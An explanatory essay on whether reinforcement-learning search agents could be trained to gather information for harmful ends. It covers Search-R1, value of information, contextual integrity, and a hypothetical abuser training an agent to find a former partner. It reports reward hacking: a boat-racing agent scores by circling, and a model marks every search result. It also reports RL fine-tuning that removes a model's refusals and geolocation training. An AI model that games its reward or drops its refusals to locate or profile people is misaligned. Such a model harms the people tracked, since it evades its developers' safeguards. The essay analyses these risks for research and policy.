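# Whether systems that learn from their environment could be trained to gather information for harmful ends

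## How a system learns from its environment, and why it learns to gather information

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It first became famous for its successes in video games and the board game Go, and developers now also use it to train language models that search the web, operate software and ask people questions. All of these activities gather information, and the method works the same way whatever the information is for. A developer can reward a system for finding a singer's birthplace, and somebody else might reward one for finding where a private person lives, how a company's computer network is laid out, or how to make a dangerous substance. Whether such training would work, and whether a similar result could arise without anyone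 intending it, depends first on how these systems learn.

### The learning loop

An RL system's environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations from, such as a game, a simulated factory, a search engine, or a person in conversation. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) describes learning as a loop. The system observes the current state of the environment and takes an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, a number that scores how well it did. A learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output) to favour actions that bring more reward over time, and the loop repeats.

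This process produces a policy, a learned rule that picks an action based on what the system has observed. Early RL programs stored the policy as a table with an entry for every situation, which is unworkable when there are as many situations as web pages. A neural network replaces the table and can produce a sensible action in a situation that never came up in training. AlphaGo, the program that beat the former world Go champion Lee Sedol, played well in that match even in board positions that had never occurred during its training. Researchers call such a system an agent, meaning only that the designer no longer picks each action. The word doesn't imply that the system is aware or responsible.

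A reward scores an action without specifying what the right action would have been. A trainer therefore needs to recognise success but does not need to know how to do the task. However, the system may reach a high score in a way the trainer never considered. Whittlestone and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the developers rewarded points, assuming that the boat with the most points would win. The agent found that it could keep raising its score by driving in circles and knocking over targets, and it never finished the race.

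### Fixed examples, simulations, live tools and learning after release

Much machine learning involves no such loop. In supervised learning, a developer collects a fixed set of inputs paired with the right outputs, and the system learns to reproduce them. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose, often works this way. For example, a developer can teach a language model to use a search engine by giving it demonstrations of good searching to imitate. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that good demonstrations are hard to produce in quantity. Reinforcement learning can work without them because the system generates its own attempts.

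The difference matters particularly for information gathering. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a bot to answer questions about films and let it ask a teacher a question before answering. In the supervised version, the researchers decided in advance how often the example dialogues contained a question, so the bot could learn to use the replies but not when to ask. The policy chose when to ask only in the RL version.

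RL can run in a simulation, where the system acts on a copy of the environment and affects nobody outside it. For a system that searches, the copy is a stored collection of documents. *LiteResearcher* (2026) goes further and builds a virtual world that has the structure of the live web but is cut off from it. Whittlestone and colleagues noticed early that private training of this kind gives the public fewer warning signs before a new system arrives.

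When a model trains with live tools, every practice attempt is also a real action. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that sent queries to a working search engine and retrieved pages from real websites. Training generated thousands of searches and page requests at a time (4,096 in their example), which the researchers spread across 50 servers.

Researchers disagree about how much training on the live web helps. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that reach beyond Wikipedia, a judge model marked 72.8% of DeepResearcher's answers correct, against 65.6% for R1-Searcher, which had trained on a fixed collection and used a live search engine only for the test. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) likewise reports that agents of the same size do consistently worse after training on static or simulated data. The Bamboogle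 gap does not isolate the effect of live training, because R1-Searcher searched only Wikipedia and summarised the top three results, while DeepResearcher could search the whole web and chose which pages to open. R1-Searcher also beat a system that could search the open web but relied on written instructions and no RL, which scored 53.6%. Skill learned on a fixed collection therefore carries over at least in part, and a developer can obtain a system that operates in the real world without training it there. Some developers plan on this. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), the agent trains on a stored snapshot of the web and then works with live search.

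A system may also keep learning after release, adjusting its parameters based on feedback from its users and surroundings. In 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues expected the first RL products to have fixed parameters. They assumed that the most important later products would keep learning, because a fixed policy performs poorly when its environment changes. A system that keeps learning needs a steady supply of new data about its environment, which gives its owner a reason to collect more, and they worried about surveillance for this reason.

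A frozen model that uses tools or keeps notes can seem to be still learning, because its behaviour changes during a task while its policy stays the same. Search results and notes enter the model's input, and its next output depends on them. DeepResearcher's page-reading component, for instance, keeps a short-term memory for each query. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that revises its estimate of what a user wants as the conversation goes on, without any training. Deleting the notes restores the earlier behaviour, but it does not remove a habit that RL has put into the parameters.

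### How a search agent learns to search

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides what to look up next. Search is the most common tool that language models are trained to use by RL. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) surveyed thirteen frameworks for this kind of training in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, and ten involved search. The standard example is *Search-R1*, in which Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models that anyone can download, run and retrain. The training questions were ordinary ones from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The environment was a search program over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

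Each attempt begins with a question and a short instruction that the model should reason first, may search any number of times, and should then answer. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the surrounding software stops it, runs the search, and inserts the three best-matching passages into the text. The model then continues and can search again or answer, up to a limit of four actions. A program compares the final answer with the reference answer and awards 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, without adding or subtracting anything for the searches.

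In one published case, a trained search agent was asked in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. It looked up the fragrance and found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi, and then ran a third search on the town before answering. A model that had undergone RL without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The researchers had not demonstrated any of the search steps, and they had deliberately left advice on how to solve problems out of the instruction.

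The quantity that training increases, writing $S$ for the search engine, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x;\,S)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x;S)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x;S)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a question from the training set $D$, and $y$ is the reasoning, queries, retrieved passages and answer that follow it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with its current parameters $\theta$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and over the outputs the model might produce for each. The first term is therefore the share of questions that the model gets right.

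The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is held fixed for comparison. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures this drift. It is the average, over the outputs the trained model now produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty, and Jin and colleagues set it to 0.001, which keeps the penalty small. If every output had become a thousand times likelier than under the starting model, the logarithm would be about 6.9 and the penalty about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The term serves to keep training stable, and it treats a shift towards better queries in the same way as a shift away from refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. Yang and colleagues found that models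 trained like this became readier to run harmful searches once a prompt had pushed them into searching first.

The passages in $y$ come from Wikipedia, not from the model, so the researchers excluded those words when they adjusted the parameters. Training therefore changes how the model searches and reasons, without pushing it to imitate Wikipedia. Without this exclusion, the average score over seven test sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

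The other comparisons help show where the gain comes from. The model with 7 billion parameters reached that average of 0.431 when trained by RL with search, and 0.276 when trained by RL on the same questions without a search engine. It reached 0.304 when given retrieved passages along with the question but no new training, and 0.207 when fine-tuned on fixed examples. Access to information and practice through RL each helped on their own, but the combination did far better than either. For about the first hundred steps of RL with search, the model's outputs grew shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because the model was calling the search engine more and more often, and the reward rose steeply.

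DeepResearcher shows the same pattern on the live web. Its reward gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the reference and deducted a point for a malformed reply. During training, its score on that overlap measure rose from 0.375 to about 0.55, and the number of tool calls rose with it. On the hardest questions, which needed four linked facts, the calls were still increasing after they had levelled off on the others. Zheng and colleagues had removed potentially harmful questions from the training data, along with every question that the untrained model could answer from memory in any of ten tries, so an agent that did not search would mostly fail on the rest.

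### Why a reward for good decisions teaches information gathering

These systems searched more often because searching led to right answers, even though nobody rewarded the searching itself. In decision theory, the benefit of gathering information in this way is called the value of information. It is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker learns a fact first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace the idea to work by Howard and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

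Suppose a learner must choose between two options, only one of which is right. The first is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and a right choice earns a reward of 1. If the learner has to guess, it does best to pick the first option every time, which earns 0.6 on average. If it can first ask someone who knows the answer, with 0.1 deducted from its reward for asking, it will always choose correctly and earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The information is worth 0.4, the difference between the reward for certain success and the average reward for the best guess, which is more than the 0.1 deducted.

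An RL system can arrive at asking without ever working this out. Suppose that at some point in training its policy asks with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses the first option. Its average reward is

$$0.9\,q + 0.6\,(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.3\,q,$$

which rises with $q$. As long as the system asks now and then, those attempts score better than the rest, and each adjustment makes asking a little more likely, until it asks every time.

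The example also shows when information is worth nothing. If the person asked is right only 80% of the time, asking earns 0.7 and is still worthwhile. If that person is right 60% of the time, the reply is no better than the guess, and asking loses 0.1. More generally, a fact has value only if it could change the decision. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent takes a penalty to see its own rewards, and the method estimates the value of seeing them by comparing how well an agent would do with and without the information. Seeing the reward is not worth the penalty in states that the agent will pass through whatever it does, however uncertain their rewards. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same principle to test language models. It values each hidden fact by how much worse the final plan is when the fact stays unknown, and it adds control facts that do not affect the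 plan. A system rewarded for good decisions therefore has reason to collect only the facts that its task depends on.

The penalty for asking matters as much as the benefit, because without one an agent almost never has a reason to stop asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that when asking carries no penalty, the expected result of asking first is never worse than that of acting at once, provided the agent picks its best action after the reply. Li and colleagues encountered this in practice. Since a reply always carries extra information, their bot would have done well to ask at every turn, so they subtracted a penalty from its reward for each question. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the penalty ranged from 0 to 2. A question therefore adds twice as much to the expected reward as it adds to the probability of a right answer, so a penalty of 2 cancels the gain even from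 a question that turns certain failure into certain success.

The bot behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. When the researchers hid relevant facts from it or misspelled the teacher's question, it always asked while the penalty for asking was low, and asked less often as the penalty rose. A bot with complete information stopped asking at a lower penalty because it had less to gain. As the badly informed bots asked less, they also got more answers wrong. These results show a learner weighing the benefit of information against a penalty that someone has written into its reward. They are weak evidence of how a modern language model would weigh a subtler penalty, because the dialogues were simulated conversations about films, with at most one question each and the type of question fixed beforehand.

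Such behaviour can also arise without reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, which needs no training, simulates the replies a user might give, estimates how much each would improve the result, and asks only if the gain is large enough to justify the question. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied users' preferences in 56 to 59% of cases, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In the same experiments, general-purpose reasoning models asked for less clarification as the researchers increased their reasoning effort.

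The rise in searching in Search-R1 is therefore unsurprising. Its reward did not penalize queries, so a right answer earned as much after three searches as after none. A cap of four actions limited the searching, and any discouragement came from poor results. When Jin and colleagues supplied five passages per search instead of three, the training reward peaked early and then declined. They suspected that irrelevant passages were teaching the model to make less use of what it retrieved.

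The worked example has so far left out the person who answers the question. Suppose the designer decides the question is an intrusion and subtracts a further 0.35 from the reward for asking it. Asking now gives a reward of 1 − 0.1 − 0.35 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 from guessing. The average reward becomes 0.6 − 0.05$q$, so every adjustment pushes $q$ down and the learner stops asking. The intrusion on the person is the same in both versions, but it affects what the system learns only if the reward includes a penalty for it.

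The designer decides what to subtract from the reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract the effort of reading questions and writing answers and the annoyance of a wrong action, all of which fall on the user. When the user wants facts about a third person, the reward does not account for that person's interests unless someone adds a term for them. A term that is too small does not change the choice, which is a difficulty for any limit built into the reward. In the example, a charge of 0.25 leaves asking at 0.65, still above the 0.6 for guessing, so the learner keeps asking. The right size also varies with the task. If the two options are equally likely, guessing earns only 0.5, and the charge of 0.35 that stopped the first learner does not stop this one. If a right choice earns 10 instead of 1, guessing earns 6 and asking earns 9.55 after the same charge, so the learner still asks.

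## What makes information gathering harmful

A designer who wants to penalize intrusive questions must first decide which questions are intrusive. People disagree about this even when no machine is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* finds no single definition, either in ordinary speech or in philosophy and law. Privacy is also only part of the subject, because a search agent can collect facts about computer networks and dangerous materials as well as people.

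A workable definition is that information gathering is harmful if the collecting itself wrongs someone, or if it makes serious harm to someone more likely without a good enough reason. The definition needs both parts because collecting can wrong a person who never loses anything by it, and facts that nobody minded sharing can do great damage. *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) likewise separates privacy violations from privacy harms and argues that each can occur without the other.

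### How collecting facts can do harm

Suppose a man secretly records a woman's movements for a month and keeps the record in a drawer. She has lost no money and may never find out, but most people would say he has already wronged her. In his 1960 classification of American privacy cases, the legal scholar William Prosser treated intrusion into a person's seclusion or private affairs as its own category, separate from anything the intruder later publishes. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that privacy is a separate right, arguing that supposed violations of it are really violations of other rights, such as the right not to be looked at or listened to. Secret watching is still wrong on her account, so the judgment that the man wronged the woman does not depend on privacy being a separate right.

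The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* describes a further reason why gathering information can be harmful, drawn from philosophers who understand freedom as not being in another's power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can change his mind. Someone who holds a detailed record of another person has this kind of power over them even without using the record.

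In other cases the information is harmless in itself, and the harm comes from how someone uses it. The neighbours and the plumber know that a certain house is empty on weekdays, and a burglar can use the same fact. In decision theory, the fact has value to both the plumber and the burglar because it affects when each will come.

Scattered facts can also become dangerous once someone puts them together. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party remarks that the first person whose confession he heard admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions that his was the first confession the priest heard. A listener needs both remarks to identify the guest as the murderer.

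Published aggregate figures can reveal private information about individuals in the same way. Suppose a firm reports that the ten people in a department earn 50,000 on average. One of them leaves, and the next report gives an average of 48,000 for the remaining nine. If nobody's pay has changed, the total has fallen from 500,000 to 432,000, so the person who left earned 68,000.

Cases like these make it hard to set a penalty for each question. The two remarks are very valuable together, but either one alone has almost no value, because a guest who hears only one has no reason to act differently. A designer who set each penalty by the danger of the single fact would set both at zero, so the reward would include no penalty for learning both facts.

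### People, computer systems and dangerous knowledge

People have a claim to some control over information about themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why. Enemies can use a person's whereabouts to hurt them. Individuals are poorly placed to bargain with companies over their data or to check how companies use it. Information from one setting, such as health care, can lead to discrimination in another. People also make different choices when they know others are watching.

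The layout of a computer network is usually not information about any particular person. Whether mapping it is harmful depends on whether the owner has agreed to the probing and on what the network protects. The same entry leaves passwords out of its discussion of personal data, since protecting a password matters only because it protects the information behind it. By that reasoning, a map of a hospital's network is more dangerous than a map of a hobbyist's, even if the maps look much alike.

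Hazardous technical knowledge is not about a person whose privacy could be violated, and it often has no owner to ask for permission, because much of it is already in print. Gathering it is therefore harmful only under the second part of the definition, when it endangers other people without a good enough reason. This can be hard to judge because the same knowledge often has peaceful uses, which is why people call it dual-use. An expert board advises the United States government on how to keep published biotechnology from aiding terrorists without slowing science.

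### Contextual integrity

The most influential attempt to say when gathering personal information is wrong is Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. She wanted to explain why people object to surveillance in public places, which older theories gave them little or no reason to do. She argued that every social setting, including public ones, has norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates this with medicine, where it is appropriate for a patient to share details of a physical condition but not of a salary. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy in this sense, even though the symptoms are no longer secret, because it is appropriate for the doctor to know them.

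In its later form, the theory describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Suppose a woman gives a shop her address, in confidence, so that it can deliver a parcel. She is both sender and subject, the shop is the recipient, the type is a home address, and the terms are confidentiality. If a shop assistant then passes the address to the woman's former husband, the sender, recipient and terms change, but the subject and type stay the same. A rule that only sorted addresses into public and private would therefore treat the two flows alike.

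The same analysis applies to facts in plain view. Nissenbaum points out that one party recording a shopper's cart on ten different days is different from ten people each glancing into it on one of those days. She also discusses the American retailer Target, which worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought, but in her view this does not entitle the shop to information about a pregnancy, and what the purchases reveal may even justify tighter limits on the purchase records. Her argument also covers a search agent that builds a profile of someone from public pages.

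A flow of information that breaks an existing norm is suspect but not necessarily wrong. The evaluator then considers whose interests it affects, which moral and political values are at stake, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers other people as well as themselves. The purposes of medicine can also count against the patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

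The theory does not cover everything in the definition above. Nissenbaum (2007) presented it as a framework for flows of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy, so it is little help with network maps or dangerous materials. The five parameters also omit what the recipient does with the information, which is what matters in the empty house case. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded.

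Some critics object that existing norms are a poor starting point because powerful people did much to shape them. Nissenbaum accepts that they may be right, but replies that existing norms get only the benefit of the doubt, and that the later steps are as likely as any method to expose an unjust convention. O'Neill, who has extended the approach from privacy to technological change in general, also argues that it can balance caution against the need for change.

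In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis criticizes those later steps because a judge who applied them would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security and other values with no ranking among them, and also decide what the setting is. Nissenbaum has compared a search engine to a library, whose readers expect confidentiality, but Google could reply that its users are customers, or that they are the product it offers to advertisers. Diamantis predicts that companies would win more of these disputes over time because they have more money and more practice in court, and that the practices that survived would become the norms for later cases.

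This objection is stronger for new services than for the shop assistant and the former husband, where it is hard to think of a value that favours the disclosure. Diamantis also accepts that every rival theory may be worse. The problem is still serious for training, because the company that writes the reward also decides how to describe the setting. Nor can developers simply adopt existing work. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models has so far applied contextual integrity without its fundamental tenets, and that this could lead to flawed designs.

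### Hard cases

A loss to the subject is not enough to make information gathering harmful. An investigative reporter gathers facts that an official wants to hide, and the official may lose office because of them. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis began the modern legal debate about privacy in 1890, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the right they proposed would not have prevented publication about people running for public office. Voters have a good reason to know how an official behaves in the job, but that reason does not extend to a record of where the official's children spend their afternoons.

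A medical interviewer asks more intimate questions than most reporters do, but the patient answers in confidence and the answers serve the treatment. If the answers went secretly to the patient's employer, the same interview would be harmful. The intimacy of a question is therefore a poor basis for penalizing a model trained to draw information out of people, since an attentive interview can look the same whoever receives the answers.

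An authorised security tester probes a company's network much as an intruder would, and the main difference is that the owner has agreed. The agreement covers only particular systems, so a tester who strays into a supplier's network is an intruder there, even if the technique is the same. The tester's report also needs protection, because it lists weaknesses that others could exploit.

The assistant that an employer gives to staff and that reports on them is harder to judge. An employee who asks it for help with a letter to a doctor may believe that nobody else will read the request. The employer may call the reporting quality control, which is the sort of dispute over the setting that Diamantis has in mind. Telling the staff would help, but Nissenbaum denies that notice and consent are enough to make a flow of information appropriate. An employee who needs the job also can't easily refuse.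 Recording finished work with the staff's knowledge is close to ordinary supervision, but secretly reporting on their health or complaints wrongs them even if the employer never acts on the reports.

Police often watch people who would never agree to it. Under the Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution, a judge can authorise a search if the police show probable cause. In the security tester's contract, the network's owner consents to a risk that falls largely on the owner, but a judge who issues a warrant consents on behalf of somebody else, so the warrant is worth little unless the judge is free to refuse it. Legal limits vary between countries, and a government can authorise surveillance of its critics. A camera that records everyone at a political rally may be lawful and still harmful under the definition, because it gives the state power over people for taking part in politics.

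### Whose purpose?

In most of these cases, whether gathering the information is harmful depends on what someone intends or has permission to do. Calling a system "trained to gather information for a harmful end" may be a claim about the trainer's purpose in building it, the user's purpose in giving it a task, or what the system has learned to pursue.

A system's developers and users can have different purposes, and the system can learn behaviour its developers did not intend. Search-R1 aimed to improve answers to factual questions, but a user could give a similar agent live search and ask it about a neighbour's debts. An employer could build an assistant to spy on staff who use it only to book travel. In a boat-racing game, the developers wanted the agent to win races, but it learned to collect points.

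An observer can find out what a system pursues by changing the circumstances and seeing which result the system still brings about. An agent that still finds a person's correct birthplace after websites change their layout has learned something more general than a route through certain pages. Few users would want an agent that has learned to keep looking into one person's affairs whatever the task.

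### Two owners with the same model

Imagine that Anna traces heirs for a law firm, and that Ben wants to find a former partner who moved away to escape him. Each trains a search agent to locate people. They use the same starting model $\theta_0$, the same practice questions $D$, the same reward $r$ and the same sequence of random numbers $s$. Assume that the computers also carry out the calculations identically. Training is then a function $F$ of these inputs, and both owners end up with the same parameters:

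$$\theta_{\text{Anna}} = F(\theta_0, D, r, s) = \theta_{\text{Ben}}.$$

The owner's intention can affect the parameters only through the inputs the owner chooses, and here Anna and Ben have chosen the same ones.

An inspector who receives one of these models, without knowing whose it is, cannot find out by testing it, because every test has the same result on both. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid\theta)}{P(\text{no harm}\mid\theta)} = \frac{P(\theta\mid\text{harm})}{P(\theta\mid\text{no harm})}\times\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})},$$

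where "harm" means that the owner intends harm. The last fraction gives the odds before the inspection. The fraction before it compares how likely a harmful and a harmless owner are to produce this model. If they are equally likely to do so, as Anna and Ben are, it equals 1, and the inspection leaves the odds where they were.

In practice, harmful and harmless owners seldom make identical choices in training, so a model can provide some evidence of its owner's intent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 1,000 owners of such agents mean harm, and that 80% of the harmful owners and 10% of the rest have trained away their model's refusal to locate people in hiding. That gives 8 harmful owners and 99 harmless ones with such a model. An inspector who finds the refusal missing should therefore raise the estimate of harmful intent from 1% to 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. An inspector who accused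 every such owner would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

The inspector can learn more about the model than about its owner. Tests can show how well the model locates people, which requests it refuses, and whether it keeps collecting information after finding the answer, but only in the situations the inspector thinks to try. These findings apply equally to Anna's copy, which would work just as well for Ben if he stole it.

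An inspector cannot tell from the agent's parameters who will read the results, whether the person sought has agreed, or whether a contract or court order covers the search. In contextual integrity, these missing facts are mainly the recipient and the terms on which the information passes. To find them, the inspector would need the owner's instructions, the search logs, any notes the agent has kept, and the relevant agreements, though in Ben's case the search log alone might be enough to expose him.

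The two models stay identical only while their parameters are frozen. If both agents keep learning after release, their parameters will diverge, because Anna will score hers on finding heirs and Ben will score his on finding one woman. An inspector might later notice that Ben's agent does unusually well on questions about a single family, which training to find heirs would not explain.

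## Training a system on purpose to gather information for harm

Suppose that Ben, who wants to find the former partner who moved away to escape him, has no suitable search agent and decides to train one. The argument that he could do it, and would gain by doing it, has four premises:

1. A learner moves towards whatever its trainer rewards.
2. A trainer can score success at harmful information gathering.
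3. A person with bad intentions can obtain a model, an environment and enough computing power.
4. Training gives the model something useful that it lacked before.

If the first three hold, Ben can carry out the training, and if the last holds, he has a reason to, since otherwise he could save his money and use the model as it is. How well they hold depends on the trainer's goal, because finding a person, getting into a computer network and collecting dangerous technical knowledge require very different things.

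### Whether a learner follows a harmful reward

The learning algorithm in Search-R1 did not depend on what the questions were about. A hostile trainer would also have to overcome the refusals that developers usually train into a language model before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested these refusals before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. The researchers trained a copy of the model as a hostile expert might, adding a stage of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive safety training, but after the added stage the copy's refusals of such requests fell to nearly 0%. It kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

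A learner will therefore follow a reward even against its earlier training. However, a reward can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. A common RL method has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares them. If an attempt earns reward $R$, and the group of attempts has average reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the method makes that attempt more or less likely in proportion to

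$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a push of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight about 99% of the time. A trainer therefore needs either a model that is already fairly close to having the skill, or easier tasks and partial credit that lead up to it.

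### Whether a trainer can score success

Scoring a model's answers is easiest when the trainer already knows the correct ones. Millions of photographs carry the coordinates of where they were taken, and *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used such photographs to train a small model to work out locations. The model can zoom in on part of a picture, run an image search on that part, and search the web for text before answering. Its reward rises as its answer gets closer to the true location, so it can start learning long before it can find the right street.

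REVERSE is a research system, and its researchers expect this kind of work to be useful in navigation, urban analysis and remote sensing. The same skill would help Ben find the woman he is looking for if she posted a picture from her new neighbourhood. The score depends only on distance, so it would be the same whether or not the person in the picture wanted anyone to know where she was.

The reward also gave credit for good intermediate steps, which was harder to get right. After each search, the model had to mark which results were useful. Li, Jia and colleagues warn that a model with no penalty for marking results soon marks all of them, so they chose a score that gives nothing for marking everything. In a comparison partway through training, the model placed 45.4% of photographs within 25 km of their true location with this part of the reward and 43.6% without it. A hostile trainer would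 run into similar problems and have to notice them.

Conversation is harder to score, because a trainer usually doesn't know what a stranger is hiding. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating conversations based on Chinese criminal cases. One language model plays a defendant consulting a lawyer. It is instructed to admit unfavourable facts if the lawyer asks about them directly, and otherwise to omit or partly conceal them. A second model plays the lawyer, and a small policy trained by RL chooses its style of questioning for each turn. Because the researchers have the case file, they can reward the policy according to how much each reply narrows the gap between what the lawyer has learned and what the file contains.

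Lawyers and doctors have good reason to want such a tool because clients and patients often leave out things that matter to their case or treatment. A fraudster could want it for other reasons. The published score is crude because it only averages how closely each item the lawyer extracted matches the most similar fact in the file. Two items that match perfectly would score as well as ten, so the score does not measure how many of the withheld facts the lawyer extracted.

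Another solution is to reward something easy to count. For *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 real interviews and hearings, and rewarded each question by the number of people, places and other named things that the reply mentioned for the first time. They intend the work for settings such as academic interviews, journalism and court proceedings. In the oral histories, one reply produced a reward of 223, while the average was 1.6. They attribute such extremes to questions that prompted very long stories. This reward favours long answers, and would be of little use to someone who wanted one particular secret.

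Capture-the-flag challenges are a convenient substitute for network break-ins. In these security puzzles, the solver proves they got in by finding a hidden piece of text, which a program can check automatically. Solving puzzles is not the same as getting through a real company's defences, however. Dangerous biological knowledge is the hardest to score, because the final test of an instruction is whether it works in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues used written questions with known answers, and they describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter. A model trained to do well on such questions may get better at answering them without becoming much more useful to an attacker.

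### Who could obtain the materials

The model is the easiest part to obtain. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, Hadley (2026) notes that people can pass on copies of an open-weight model and that its developer cannot recall it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the larger gpt-oss model is downloaded over 3 million times a month. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that researchers have found versions tuned for malicious tasks. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make removing them more laborious.

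Ben can also get training environments, since he can use the same search engines as everybody else. Li, Jia and colleagues cut the cost of live searches by more than 90% by storing search results in advance and reusing them during training. They trained REVERSE on 32 data-centre processors, and De Lima and Yang used three workstation processors. The policy in RPS, which only chooses among styles of questioning, is a four-layer network. A company or a criminal group could easily afford costs like these, and a determined individual could afford the smaller ones.

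Wallace and colleagues assumed much greater resources. Their hypothetical adversary understands machine learning, has good RL software, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data. Removing refusals alone seems to be far cheaper. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports second-hand that researchers found an expert could cut a model's refusals from 100% to 5% with about ten hours of work and under $500 of computing. The researchers reported that the model kept nearly all its capabilities.

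One objection is that expertise, data and reliable scoring are all scarce, and that the few people who have all three have little need for a specially trained model. This objection is strong for biology, where experts have to write good questions and a trainer who cannot judge the answers would not notice if the reward were teaching the wrong thing. It is much weaker for locating people, because REVERSE could draw on 4 million photographs that already came with answers.

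Lack of expertise may also become less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding assistants are reducing the skill and experience needed to fine-tune biological models, a separate class of models trained on genetic sequences. This help does not give people the judgement to tell a good answer from a bad one. But only the people who train such models need that scarce expertise. One expert can train and publish a model that thousands of people with no expertise can then download, as already happens with models stripped of their refusals.

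### What training adds to finding places and questioning people

REVERSE gives the clearest measurements of what each stage of training contributes. Li, Jia and colleagues tested the model on 2,997 photographs from around the world and counted answers without readable coordinates as wrong.

| Version of the REVERSE model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 8.5% | 32.3% | 71.3% |
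| Untrained, with tools | 11.2% | 36.0% | 83.0% |
| After training on located photographs, no tools | 18.1% | 42.5% | 100% |
| After demonstrations of tool use | 20.0% | 43.7% | 90.5% |
| After RL | 22.5% | 48.3% | 99.1% |

The full training raised the share of photographs placed within 25 km by 12.3 percentage points over the untrained model with tools. Reinforcement learning added 4.6 of those points, and training on fixed examples and demonstrations added the rest. Part of the total gain came from the model learning to finish with a usable answer. Among usable answers, the untrained model with tools placed about 43% within 25 km, and the fully trained model about 49%. The difference was larger within 1 km, at about 13% and 23%. These comparisons of usable answers are rough, because the photographs the untrained model managed to answer may have been easier.

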